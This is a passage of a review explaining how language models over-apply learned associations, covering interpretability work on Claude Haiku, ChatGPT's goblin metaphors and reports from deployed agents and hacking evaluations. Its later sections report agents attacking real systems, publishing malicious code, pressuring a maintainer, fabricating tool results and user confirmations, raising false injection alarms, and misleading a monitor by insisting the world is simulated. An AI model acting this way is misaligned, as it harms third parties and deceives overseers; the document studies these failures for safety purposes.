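In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a different error in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They trained another network to break the model's activity down into internal features, patterns that each become active for a recognisable subject, such as Michael Jordan or unfamiliar names. (These are part of the model's computation, unlike the input features that serve as cues.) The researchers then traced which internal features raised or lowered the activity of others.

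When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku responded that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When given the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to complete outside a conversation, it output "pickleball". The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that appears to be active by default in any conversation. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppress this group, and the model outputs "basketball".

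Researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Turning on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes made Haiku respond with words suggesting uncertainty.

The same mechanism can also fail when researchers don't intervene on the model. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Several of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined that question too.

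A model has usually learned a lot about the people and things that appear often in its training data, so a familiar name is a good sign that it can answer. But it can recognise Karpathy's name without having learned what he has written. The model over-applies the association when it responds to the familiar name by answering, even though it lacks the particular fact. This helps explain why it gave a title at all, while the missing fact explains why the title is wrong.

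Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar patterns for known and unknown names. Changing these patterns could make a model refuse questions about familiar subjects or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They found the patterns in a model without chat training, but changing them also affected the chat version, which suggests that fine-tuning had repurposed an existing mechanism.

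*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models questions about scientists, with a right and a wrong candidate for each answer. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. This counts against the idea that models choose whichever name they have seen most. It is compatible with the Haiku mechanism, because a model may know enough about a very famous scientist to rule that person out. The risk of error would then be greatest for names that the model recognizes but knows too little about to answer correctly.

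Models also invent facts about names that they cannot recognise. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about made-up subjects. When asked which constellation "Bolo-03459" belongs to, one model answered "Scorpius". For some relations, a single linear formula can turn the model's representation of almost any subject into an answer, even if the subject doesn't exist. The better such a formula fitted a relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84 across 15 relations.

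### Whether models decline by default

Work on newer open models gives a different picture from Haiku's default refusal. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. Some of their questions could be answered, while others had no known answer or came without the information needed to answer them. Just before the model began its reply, they calculated

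Δ = highest score of a token that begins an answer − highest score of a token that begins an "I don't know"

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. This prediction matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. On average, Δ was lower for unanswerable questions, so the models contained some information about which questions they should decline. But Δ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

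Nguyen and colleagues traced Δ to a median of 5.2% of each model's components. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, and those that favoured declining tended to act later. Strengthening the components that favoured declining reduced needless answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even extreme strengthening didn't eliminate needless answers, whereas strengthening the components that favoured answering almost eliminated needless refusals.

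In these models, a tendency to answer builds up first, and the correction that follows is often too weak. In Haiku, the tendency to decline seems to be present from the start, until something suppresses it. The models may work differently, but the questions also differed. Some involved a missing document and others an unknown name, and a model could have separate mechanisms for the two.

### Refusals and dangerous words

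Research on Haiku also provides some evidence about false alarms. The model would write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but refused to write one for using them together, because the mixture releases a toxic gas. The researchers found features for particular dangers that feed into general features for harmful requests, which lead to a refusal. They suggest that the model learns about separate dangers in pre-training and that fine-tuning connects them to refusal.

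One experiment suggests that Haiku needs more than a single alarming word to trigger this route, although such a trigger would explain why some models refuse to help stop a computer process. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in a puzzle and asked how to make one. Haiku wrote out the word and began to answer before refusing. Strengthening internal features for bombs in general raised the chance of refusal at that point to no more than 6%, while strengthening a feature for making a bomb could produce a refusal immediately. In this case, the model had to connect the dangerous object with the request to make it. However, the experiment examined a danger that Haiku at first missed, and the researchers did not trace a refusal of a harmless request.

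### The seahorse emoji

There has never been a seahorse emoji, but in 2025 several chatbots answered that there was one and then failed to print it. heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes a long reply full of other emojis and self-corrections such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all".

Models' false belief that a seahorse emoji exists and their failure to print one need separate explanations. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes an analysis by Theia Vogel, who suggests two possible sources for the belief. Models may have learned the mistake from the many people who also think the emoji exists. Or they may have inferred it from the many other sea animals that do have emojis, which would be over-application. Both are guesses, and analyzing how the model prints an emoji cannot show which is right.

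Vogel used the logit lens to examine how a model tries to print a seahorse emoji. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation. To write "hello", a model has to build a list of numbers similar to the one that represents the token "hello". For a seahorse emoji, its layers build a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". This would work if the emoji existed, but it doesn't, so the scoring step produces the closest available token.

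A simplified example shows how the wrong emoji comes out. Suppose each token has just three properties, and the model's last layer gives "sea" and "horse" a weight of 1 and "emoji" a weight of 2:

| Possible output | Sea | Horse | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse emoji, if it existed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fish emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Horse emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| The word "seahorse" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

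The best-matching emoji is missing from the vocabulary, so a fish or horse emoji gets the highest score instead. The earlier layers contain no information that this will happen. Once the model outputs the fish, the fish becomes part of its input, and the model can detect the mistake. If it still treats the missing emoji as real, its next attempt goes through the same scoring step and fails again.

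Futurism connected ChatGPT's behaviour with sycophancy, which might explain why it agrees that the emoji exists but not why it prints a horse. The layer-by-layer account explains the horse better, but outsiders can run this analysis only on models with public weights, so applying it to ChatGPT is an inference. heise online found that Gemini and Meta AI gave the right answer and had information about the blog post on the phenomenon. They may have been right because the explanation was already online, rather than because they work differently inside.

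### From single cases to general claims

If changing a component removes an error, and changing comparable components does not, the component helps cause that error in the cases tested, though it may not be the only cause. Anthropic's researchers often had to change internal features far beyond their normal levels to get an interesting effect. They also expected Haiku to decline the question about Michael Jordan when they turned on the features for unfamiliar names, but it did not. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

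Errors that look alike may also have different causes. Earlier researchers had identified heads responsible for contextual entrainment, a tendency to repeat words already in the prompt. None of the twenty heads that Kukreja and colleagues ranked highest for intrusion were among them. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) examines entrainment and distinguishes components shared across kinds of fact from those that depend on the kind of fact. Disabling one set of heads may therefore not fix every error caused by irrelevant text.

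Larger models make the same errors, but not necessarily in the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that the added sentence supplied the leading answer in about 24% of prompts for Llama 3 70B and about 25% for the 8B model, but they did not trace the circuits in the larger model. In two models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, Nguyen and colleagues found components that influence whether the model answers. None of these 2026 studies examined the internals of a leading commercial model.

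Internal evidence also cannot determine whether an association is appropriate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, Haiku read about a pregnant patient with a headache, high blood pressure and liver abnormalities. Internal features for these signs activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and the model suggested asking about other symptoms of that condition. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the most likely suggestion changed to a symptom of gallbladder disease. The route from cue to association to answer has the same form as the one from Honda to "Japanese". Preeclampsia is a sensible inference because of medical facts, which no measurement of the model's activity could have established.

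## Reports from deployed systems and live evaluations

Researchers who study a model in the laboratory can choose its inputs and repeat them. When a deployed model makes a strange error, investigators have no prepared control prompt and must work back from the error to its cause. Their success depends largely on what they can inspect. A developer can examine the training data, the rewards and millions of conversations, while a user may have only a log file.

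### Creature metaphors in ChatGPT

The best-documented case, and one of the least harmful, is ChatGPT's growing habit of putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

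These figures do not show how common the words were, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions of goblins per million responses and a rise from 4 to 11 per hundred are both increases of 175%. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

After a larger rise in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4, OpenAI searched more thoroughly for the cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, Nerdy, added a system prompt asking for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it. OpenAI took this as evidence that a general internet trend was not the cause, because a trend should have spread the word more evenly across responses. The figures do not show that training was at fault, because a prompt that asks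 for playful language might produce extra mentions of goblins in any model.

OpenAI audited its training rewards by comparing answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by those words would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them showing the higher scores. Even with only 21 datasets, chance alone would produce 16 or more about once in 75 times.

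OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so in principle the model could have learned to mention goblins only then. To check, OpenAI tracked the mentions during training both with and without the prompt. They rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though from a lower starting point without the prompt. This is the strongest evidence of over-application in the case, because the reward had linked creatures to one style of conversation and the model applied that link where nobody had asked for the style.

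OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit further. The company uses some of a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, so a rewarded answer that mentions a goblin can become an example for later training. The model then mentions goblins more often, which creates more such examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

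OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy option. This would be expected from the feedback loop. For Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning the creatures.

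OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, which is how Murray and colleagues confirmed the source of Tülu 3's habits. The audit also does not explain why creatures caught on rather than some other playful image, though few users could have got nearly as far.

The goblins did little harm. They were metaphors rather than false claims, so they are not ghosts in the informal sense. They were easy to count once somebody thought to search for the word. A habit such as siding with the user too readily can't be found by searching for a single word, so it might spread in the same way for much longer.

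### Attacks that were missing from the logs

A prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions to a model in material the model will read, such as a web page or the output of a command. In June 2026, programmers using Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code reported getting warnings about injections that they could not find.

凤凰网's *Claude Opus 4.8的灵异事件* (2026), a Chinese news article (roughly, "The supernatural case of Claude Opus 4.8"), collects several of these accounts. One programmer was adjusting server software when the model generated a warning that a command's output contained an injected order to delete the user's home directory, and refused to continue. Users of the forum Linux.do described similar episodes. In some, the model audited the computer's tools and configuration files and finally flagged the service that relayed its messages as suspicious.

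Developers then compared the warnings with the raw session logs and found no attack. In bug report 67624 in Claude Code's public repository, the model acted as if the user had confirmed an operation when the user had written nothing, then pushed unchecked code to the user's repository. This is the most concrete damage in any of the accounts. According to the article, all the evidence comes from forum posts and unverified screenshots.

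Tampering is a serious rival explanation. Many of the users reached the model through third-party relays, services that forward requests to Anthropic and pass back the replies. Whoever controls a relay could add text to a request. Claude Code keeps its session logs on the user's computer, so the added text would reach the model without appearing in the log. The clean logs therefore can't rule out a real attack, and if there was one, the model was right to suspect the relay. Repeating the sessions over a direct connection to Anthropic would be a fairly simple check, but nobody appears to have published one.

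Some developers instead blamed Anthropic's training, guessing that heavy practice in resisting injections had taught the model to treat ordinary engineering noise as hostile. That would be a clear case of over-application. However, in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust to injections than Opus 4.7 in several agentic settings, and needless refusals had fallen substantially. A model that had simply become more suspicious should have resisted real attacks better. The guess could still be right if the model had become worse at telling attacks from ordinary text, since it could then both miss more real attacks and raise more false alarms.

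A third possibility is that the model invented the text it then warned about. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), an independent guide based on users' bug reports, describes how this could start. Claude Code can run several tools at once. If one fails, the program may cancel the others, which then return empty results. Opus 4.8 then sometimes made up the output it expected, and in one report it also made up an instruction from the user.

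If a model invented a hostile instruction in this way and then noticed it, the result would look just like the warnings from June. This last step is conjecture, but the same mechanism could also explain the confirmation that no user gave. The email agent in madewithlove's post, which invented an injection and then followed it, seems to have combined the same two errors.

There is somewhat better evidence that the model invented results in general. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes a session where the model quoted an air fare of $891 a person before the search had returned anything, when the real fare was about $645. In another session, an operator read the raw log and found no request for a tool that the model said it had run. The missing entry is more informative here than in the injection cases, because Claude Code runs a tool only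 when it receives a request for one, and it records those requests.

The guide and the article appear to come from the same person, who also sells a handbook on such failures, so they are not independent sources. But the bug reports they draw on come from many users. Several of those users said the problems stopped when they switched back to Opus 4.7, although Yurukusa concedes that no controlled test supports this.

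Young, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, reported a related error when Claude Code was monitoring training runs in an unattended loop. Between checks, the model sometimes wrote itself a message, including the marker that opens a user's turn, and then followed the instructions in it. Some of these messages changed how it monitored the runs. A commenter asked whether the behaviour was new with Opus 4.7. If so, going back to that version might not fix it.

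Over-application might explain Young's case. In most training conversations, the user sends another message after the assistant replies. A loop in which nobody writes for hours is unusual, so the model may supply the message that normally comes next. A user with enough time and credit could probably test this guess by varying how long the model goes without a message and counting the user messages it invents.

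The evidence for invented results and instructions is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that a learned association triggered the injection warnings is weak. The known harms are refused work, wasted time and that one code push.

### A real project with a matching name

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had far better records of its own incident. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave seven models a hacking exercise in July 2026. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and solve a challenge there, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

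Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The project was unrelated to the exercise, but the agent "appeared to mistakenly believe" that the project was connected to its task, according to a figure from AISI's technical report quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026).

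According to *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, an account of the technical report by the risk-analysis company Chaos Labs, the agent searched for names from the fictional setting and found a project whose name contained one of the keywords. Activity around that project led it to a second developer, whose public email address shared a term with the exercise's network records. The agent concluded that both developers were part of the exercise.

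A match like this is usually a coincidence on the open internet, whereas in a constructed puzzle it is usually a clue, because the designer chose the names. If a site hosts 100 million projects and one in a million has the keyword in its name, a search will return about 100 projects even if none is related to the exercise. The second match may be weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may have had many chances to find such a match. If the agent compared 30 details about a developer with 30 terms from the exercise, and each pair had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or about 59%.

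If AISI has interpreted the agent correctly, this would be a clear example of over-application, with the shared name as the cue. But AISI says that its analysis so far gives a mixed picture, and that it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged it more likely that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Yet the agent seems to have counted the developers as part of the exercise. These judgments are compatible because a designer could plant clues on a real website, so recognising that the site was real would not have been enough to correct the mistake about the people.

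In a number of runs, the agents also had a strong reason to accept a poor match, because an error in the prompt led them to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. This pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. Separating the influence of the names from that of the pressure would require repeating the exercise with names that match nothing online.

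AISI found that no real-world harm resulted. A maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment. Chaos Labs points out that the agents still created real accounts and that some of their code ran in other people's containers. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented harm, and only narrowly.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake over a company's name, with worse results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an exercise with a fictional target company, in which a configuration error had left the model connected to the internet. In four runs, the model attacked a real company with a similar name. The attacks included downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognized in its reasoning that the company was real, but assumed it was a permitted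 target because the name matched and the model could reach it.

Anthropic tested something close to a control prompt by replaying parts of the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model went ahead much less often. Its assumption that it had permission therefore seems to have influenced what it did, so over-application is better supported as an explanation here than in the AISI case.

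### Real systems taken for a simulation

Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, the prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic first described three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation.

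In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm.

In the most worrying of the incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python programmers install software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that deliberately examine new packages. The model then got into one firm's live database.

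Throughout the run, the model's written reasoning mostly described the internet as simulated. To test whether the model could have recognized its mistake, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run to separate copies of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of cases.

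Part of that gap is reasonable, because the prompt had said that there was no internet access, and a model should give that some weight. Suppose it started with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of a real system was three times as likely to appear on the real internet. Five independent signs would multiply the odds of a real system by 3⁵, or 243, which makes its probability

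243 / (243 + 99) ≈ 71%

The run lasted more than 1,800 actions. To keep dismissing the evidence, the model had to assume the simulation could produce all of it, and it wrote roughly that. For example, when the security firms' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise. A perfect replica of the internet could produce any evidence, but it is hard to see why anyone would build one for a single exercise.

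The 79% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for output from a genuine simulation. Good simulations look real, so the copies might have called much of that output real too.

If the mistaken belief caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by replaying the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet changed what the model did. With that line, it never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

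Anthropic found a similar pattern when it questioned the model during the run. Soon after the model chose its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when it published the package. The model admitted possible harm more often when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, against 13%). When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

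These results are evidence against the explanation that the model sincerely mistook the internet for a simulation and would otherwise have behaved well. Anthropic suspects that the model was partly just continuing what it was already doing. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came at the end of the prompt, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it.

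Over-application may still have contributed. Nearly every hacking exercise in a model's training is presumably simulated, so a model might learn to treat everything as simulated whenever a task looks like an exercise. The post on feature strength raised a similar worry about hacking exercises. But when Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and nothing as specific as the reward behind the goblins. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they did not become more common as training went on.

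An unnamed research model that Anthropic uses internally made a mistake that was closer to an honest one. Its assigned target shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model spent roughly 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. Some of the evidence supported this, such as replies that arrived implausibly fast. But the model judged only 31% of the evidence to be signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw the pieces one at a time judged 66% to be.

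Acting on its conclusion, the model broke into systems belonging to unrelated organisations. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but this was partly luck. In replays from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never backed off when a fictitious name replaced the real one, but always did when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real.

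So the belief did affect this model's behaviour, and something like a wish for a solution probably affected the belief. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always abandoned the task within four turns of finding its target gone.

A model's false account of its situation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

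In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But these models always said beforehand that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The copy can therefore show how willing a model is to do harm in what looks like an exercise, but not whether it would mistake the real world for an exercise.

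### What case reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure happens. Calculating how often it happens requires both the number of errors and the number of occasions on which an error could have occurred, and the second number is usually missing or hard to define.

Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on how many transcripts are counted. After discovering the fourth incident, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The four incidents comprised seven runs, or one in 69 million transcripts. The original search covered about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which the model might have reached the internet, and found six of the seven runs, or one in 23,500. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times the first. The first includes an enormous number of transcripts in which no break-in could have happened,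 and the second comes from a search that missed some relevant transcripts. Both rates count break-ins of any cause, so neither measures how often models over-apply learned associations.

AISI's figures look more like a rate, since such behaviour occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%). But those runs were part of a difficult exercise with open internet access, no filters and sometimes a faulty prompt, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

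Bug reports are even weaker evidence. One of the reports about Opus 4.8's tool calls had more than 60 reactions from other users by early June, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many sessions ran without trouble. People also tend to report errors that are funny, frightening or expensive. They are more likely to start a forum thread about a model that accuses its user of hacking than about one that leans slightly towards the wrong answer because of a stray word in the prompt. Once a thread is popular, more people look for the same error, so reports can increase even if the error hasn't become more common.

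Of these cases, only the goblin one included counts from ordinary use, which were possible because a program can search for a word. Most over-applied associations can't be found that way. To estimate how often they cause errors, a developer would have to sample ordinary sessions at random, including those that nobody complained about, judge whether each answer relied on an association that didn't apply, and rerun the doubtful ones without the suspected cue. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model because they don't have the sessions.

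## Trials of ways to detect and reduce the errors

Reviewing random sessions by hand is slow, so developers want software that flags doubtful answers. Many such detectors look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports a test of 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right, even in chat models, whose probabilities did not match their actual accuracy. But an over-applied association can lead a model to assign a high probability to a wrong answer, which leaves little uncertainty for these detectors to pick up.

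### Detectors that look for uncertainty

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested detectors on links they had planted between surnames and personal attributes. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on texts about 10,000 of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute, and otherwise a program chose it at random. They varied the strength of the link by setting ρ to values from 0 to 0.9.

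They then asked the models where people were born. Some of the people came from the training data, and others were new people whom the researchers had created by changing a middle name. The model could only guess about the new people, and the detectors had to pick out those guesses. They used:

- perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words it wrote;
- logit entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens;
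- window entropy, which does the same within short stretches of text;
- an attention score, calculated from the activity of the attention heads;
- a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise false answers from the model's internal activity.

Some of these methods worked well when ρ was 0, but they got sharply worse as ρ rose, and most were no longer reliable at 0.9. The same happened when Wang and colleagues taught the invented facts to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

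Suppose there are 100 possible cities. With ρ at 0, the surname gives no information, so a sensible guess about a new person's city has a probability of 1%, while the model may give nearly 100% to the city of a person it has learned about. With ρ at 0.9, the surname alone justifies a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/100, or 90.1%, for the new person. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't help much either, since about nine in ten answers about the new person would name the same city.

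Wang and colleagues proved, for a simplified type of classifier, that a score threshold can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. In a region of the input space where 99% of the training labels agree, a classifier that generalises well gives even unseen inputs a score close to 0.98 (0.99 minus 0.01), so no fixed threshold below 0.98 will flag them. A classifier that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new inputs.

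The models' confidence was reasonable in one sense, because their guesses would have been right about 90% of the time if the new people's birth cities had been assigned in the same way as the others'. The detectors failed because confidence can come from a strong link as well as from a remembered fact. Confidence that comes from a link is misplaced when the model is asked about people for whom the link doesn't hold.

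Training the models to decline did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added questions about unknown people with the answer "I don't know", much as Kang and colleagues had done with unfamiliar trivia. As ρ rose, the models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

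The evidence from finished models is less direct, because nobody knows the value of ρ in their training data. Wang and colleagues estimated it from how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" overlaps with the wrong society about eight times as much as with the right one.

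Across four models, including GPT-5, answers with more overlap had higher stated confidence and more agreement among ten attempts. The researchers could also use the other detectors on the two smaller models, where most detectors did barely better than chance on the group with the most overlap. Questions in that group may differ in other ways, such as how plausible the wrong answers are, so the planted links are better evidence of the cause.

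### Finding the cue by editing the input

Comparing a model's output with and without a cue works even when the model is confident, but somebody first has to suspect the cue. The benchmark by Shaib and colleagues, for example, tests only for sentence patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated both the search for cues and the comparison. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that gives true or false for any input.
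2. A program runs this code on the labelled data. It keeps patterns that go with a particular label in two separate parts of the data.
3. The program checks whether the classifier favours that label even on examples where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model edits inputs to remove the pattern while keeping the right answer the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

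Ravuru and Srivastava applied this method to BERT and its successor RoBERTa, both trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The first two steps cut 625 proposed patterns to ten. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Both models treated shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first, and removing the overlap lowered the probability they gave that answer by 11 to 15 percentage points.

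The pattern most strongly linked to a label in the data failed the final test on both models. It paired a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong link in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this pattern is a doubtful example. Removing it still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, close to the 7.9 points for a pattern that passed. It occurred in only about 1% of the relevant examples, so the test may have had too little data.

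Film reviews provided a useful check because words such as "excellent" are both strongly linked to positive reviews and good evidence of a positive opinion. None of the 13 testable patterns passed, and removing one changed the probability by less than a percentage point on average.

The method did less well at separating good evidence from bad in online comments. Removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect on judgements of toxicity, lowering the probability of "toxic" by about 67 points. But an insult is normally a good reason to call a comment toxic, and deleting it may make the comment less toxic. The edits also introduced some errors, and in an audit of 100, six had changed the right answer. The method can find what a classifier relies on, but a person still has to judge whether that reliance is a mistake.

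Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the classifiers on more balanced data. On HANS, a test in which shared words are often misleading, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing would give 50%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary examples by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points. For online comments, accuracy on the lowest-scoring group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The retraining method that worked best on one task worked poorly on the other.

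UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can detect, which excludes most differences of tone or topic. It also needs the training data and a fixed set of labels whose probabilities it can compare. Chatbots give open-ended replies instead of labels, and the companies behind the leading ones keep their training data secret. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's first two steps on human preferences between chatbot answers and found cues such as length and formatting, but they did not test whether any model relied on them.

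### More variety and more counterexamples

Once developers know the cue, they can remove it from the training data, as OpenAI did with creature words. If they don't know it, they can try to make the data so varied that no single cue is reliable. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes including more kinds of decision, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control, and varying details that shouldn't matter, such as length and setting. The post cites a 2016 experiment in which varying the wall textures, lighting and furniture in a simulator greatly improved flight in the real world.

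It offers no trial on the safety of language models, and it warns that the extra training could backfire if it conflicts with the rest of the training. In Clarke and colleagues' work on bird names, adding 20,000 harmless examples made the unwanted persona appear far more often, which is another reason for caution. Plaut argues that no training set can cover every case. For example, a robot that has only made coffee on an empty worktop has not learned whether it may break a vase in its way.

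In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model against some false cues also protects it against others. They used models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors caused by a misleading cue, such as mistaking someone walking with ski poles for a skier. For each candidate, they generated images with and without the cue, and kept the candidate only if at least one of three models did at least 30 points worse with the cue. This left 124 kinds of false cue, each with one original image and ten synthetic ones.

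Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on most of these kinds and tested them on about 25 others. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Unseen cues, Llama 3.2 11B | Unseen cues, Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Ordinary images, Llama | Ordinary images, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary images | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading images | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
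| Synthetic misleading images | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic misleading and ordinary images | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The models also improved greatly on unseen cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene. But they also lost 14 to 17 points on ordinary images, which attending to the whole scene should not cause. They may partly have learned to avoid the obvious answer, because it was wrong in all the misleading examples. Avoiding it would improve performance on any misleading cue but reduce it on other images.

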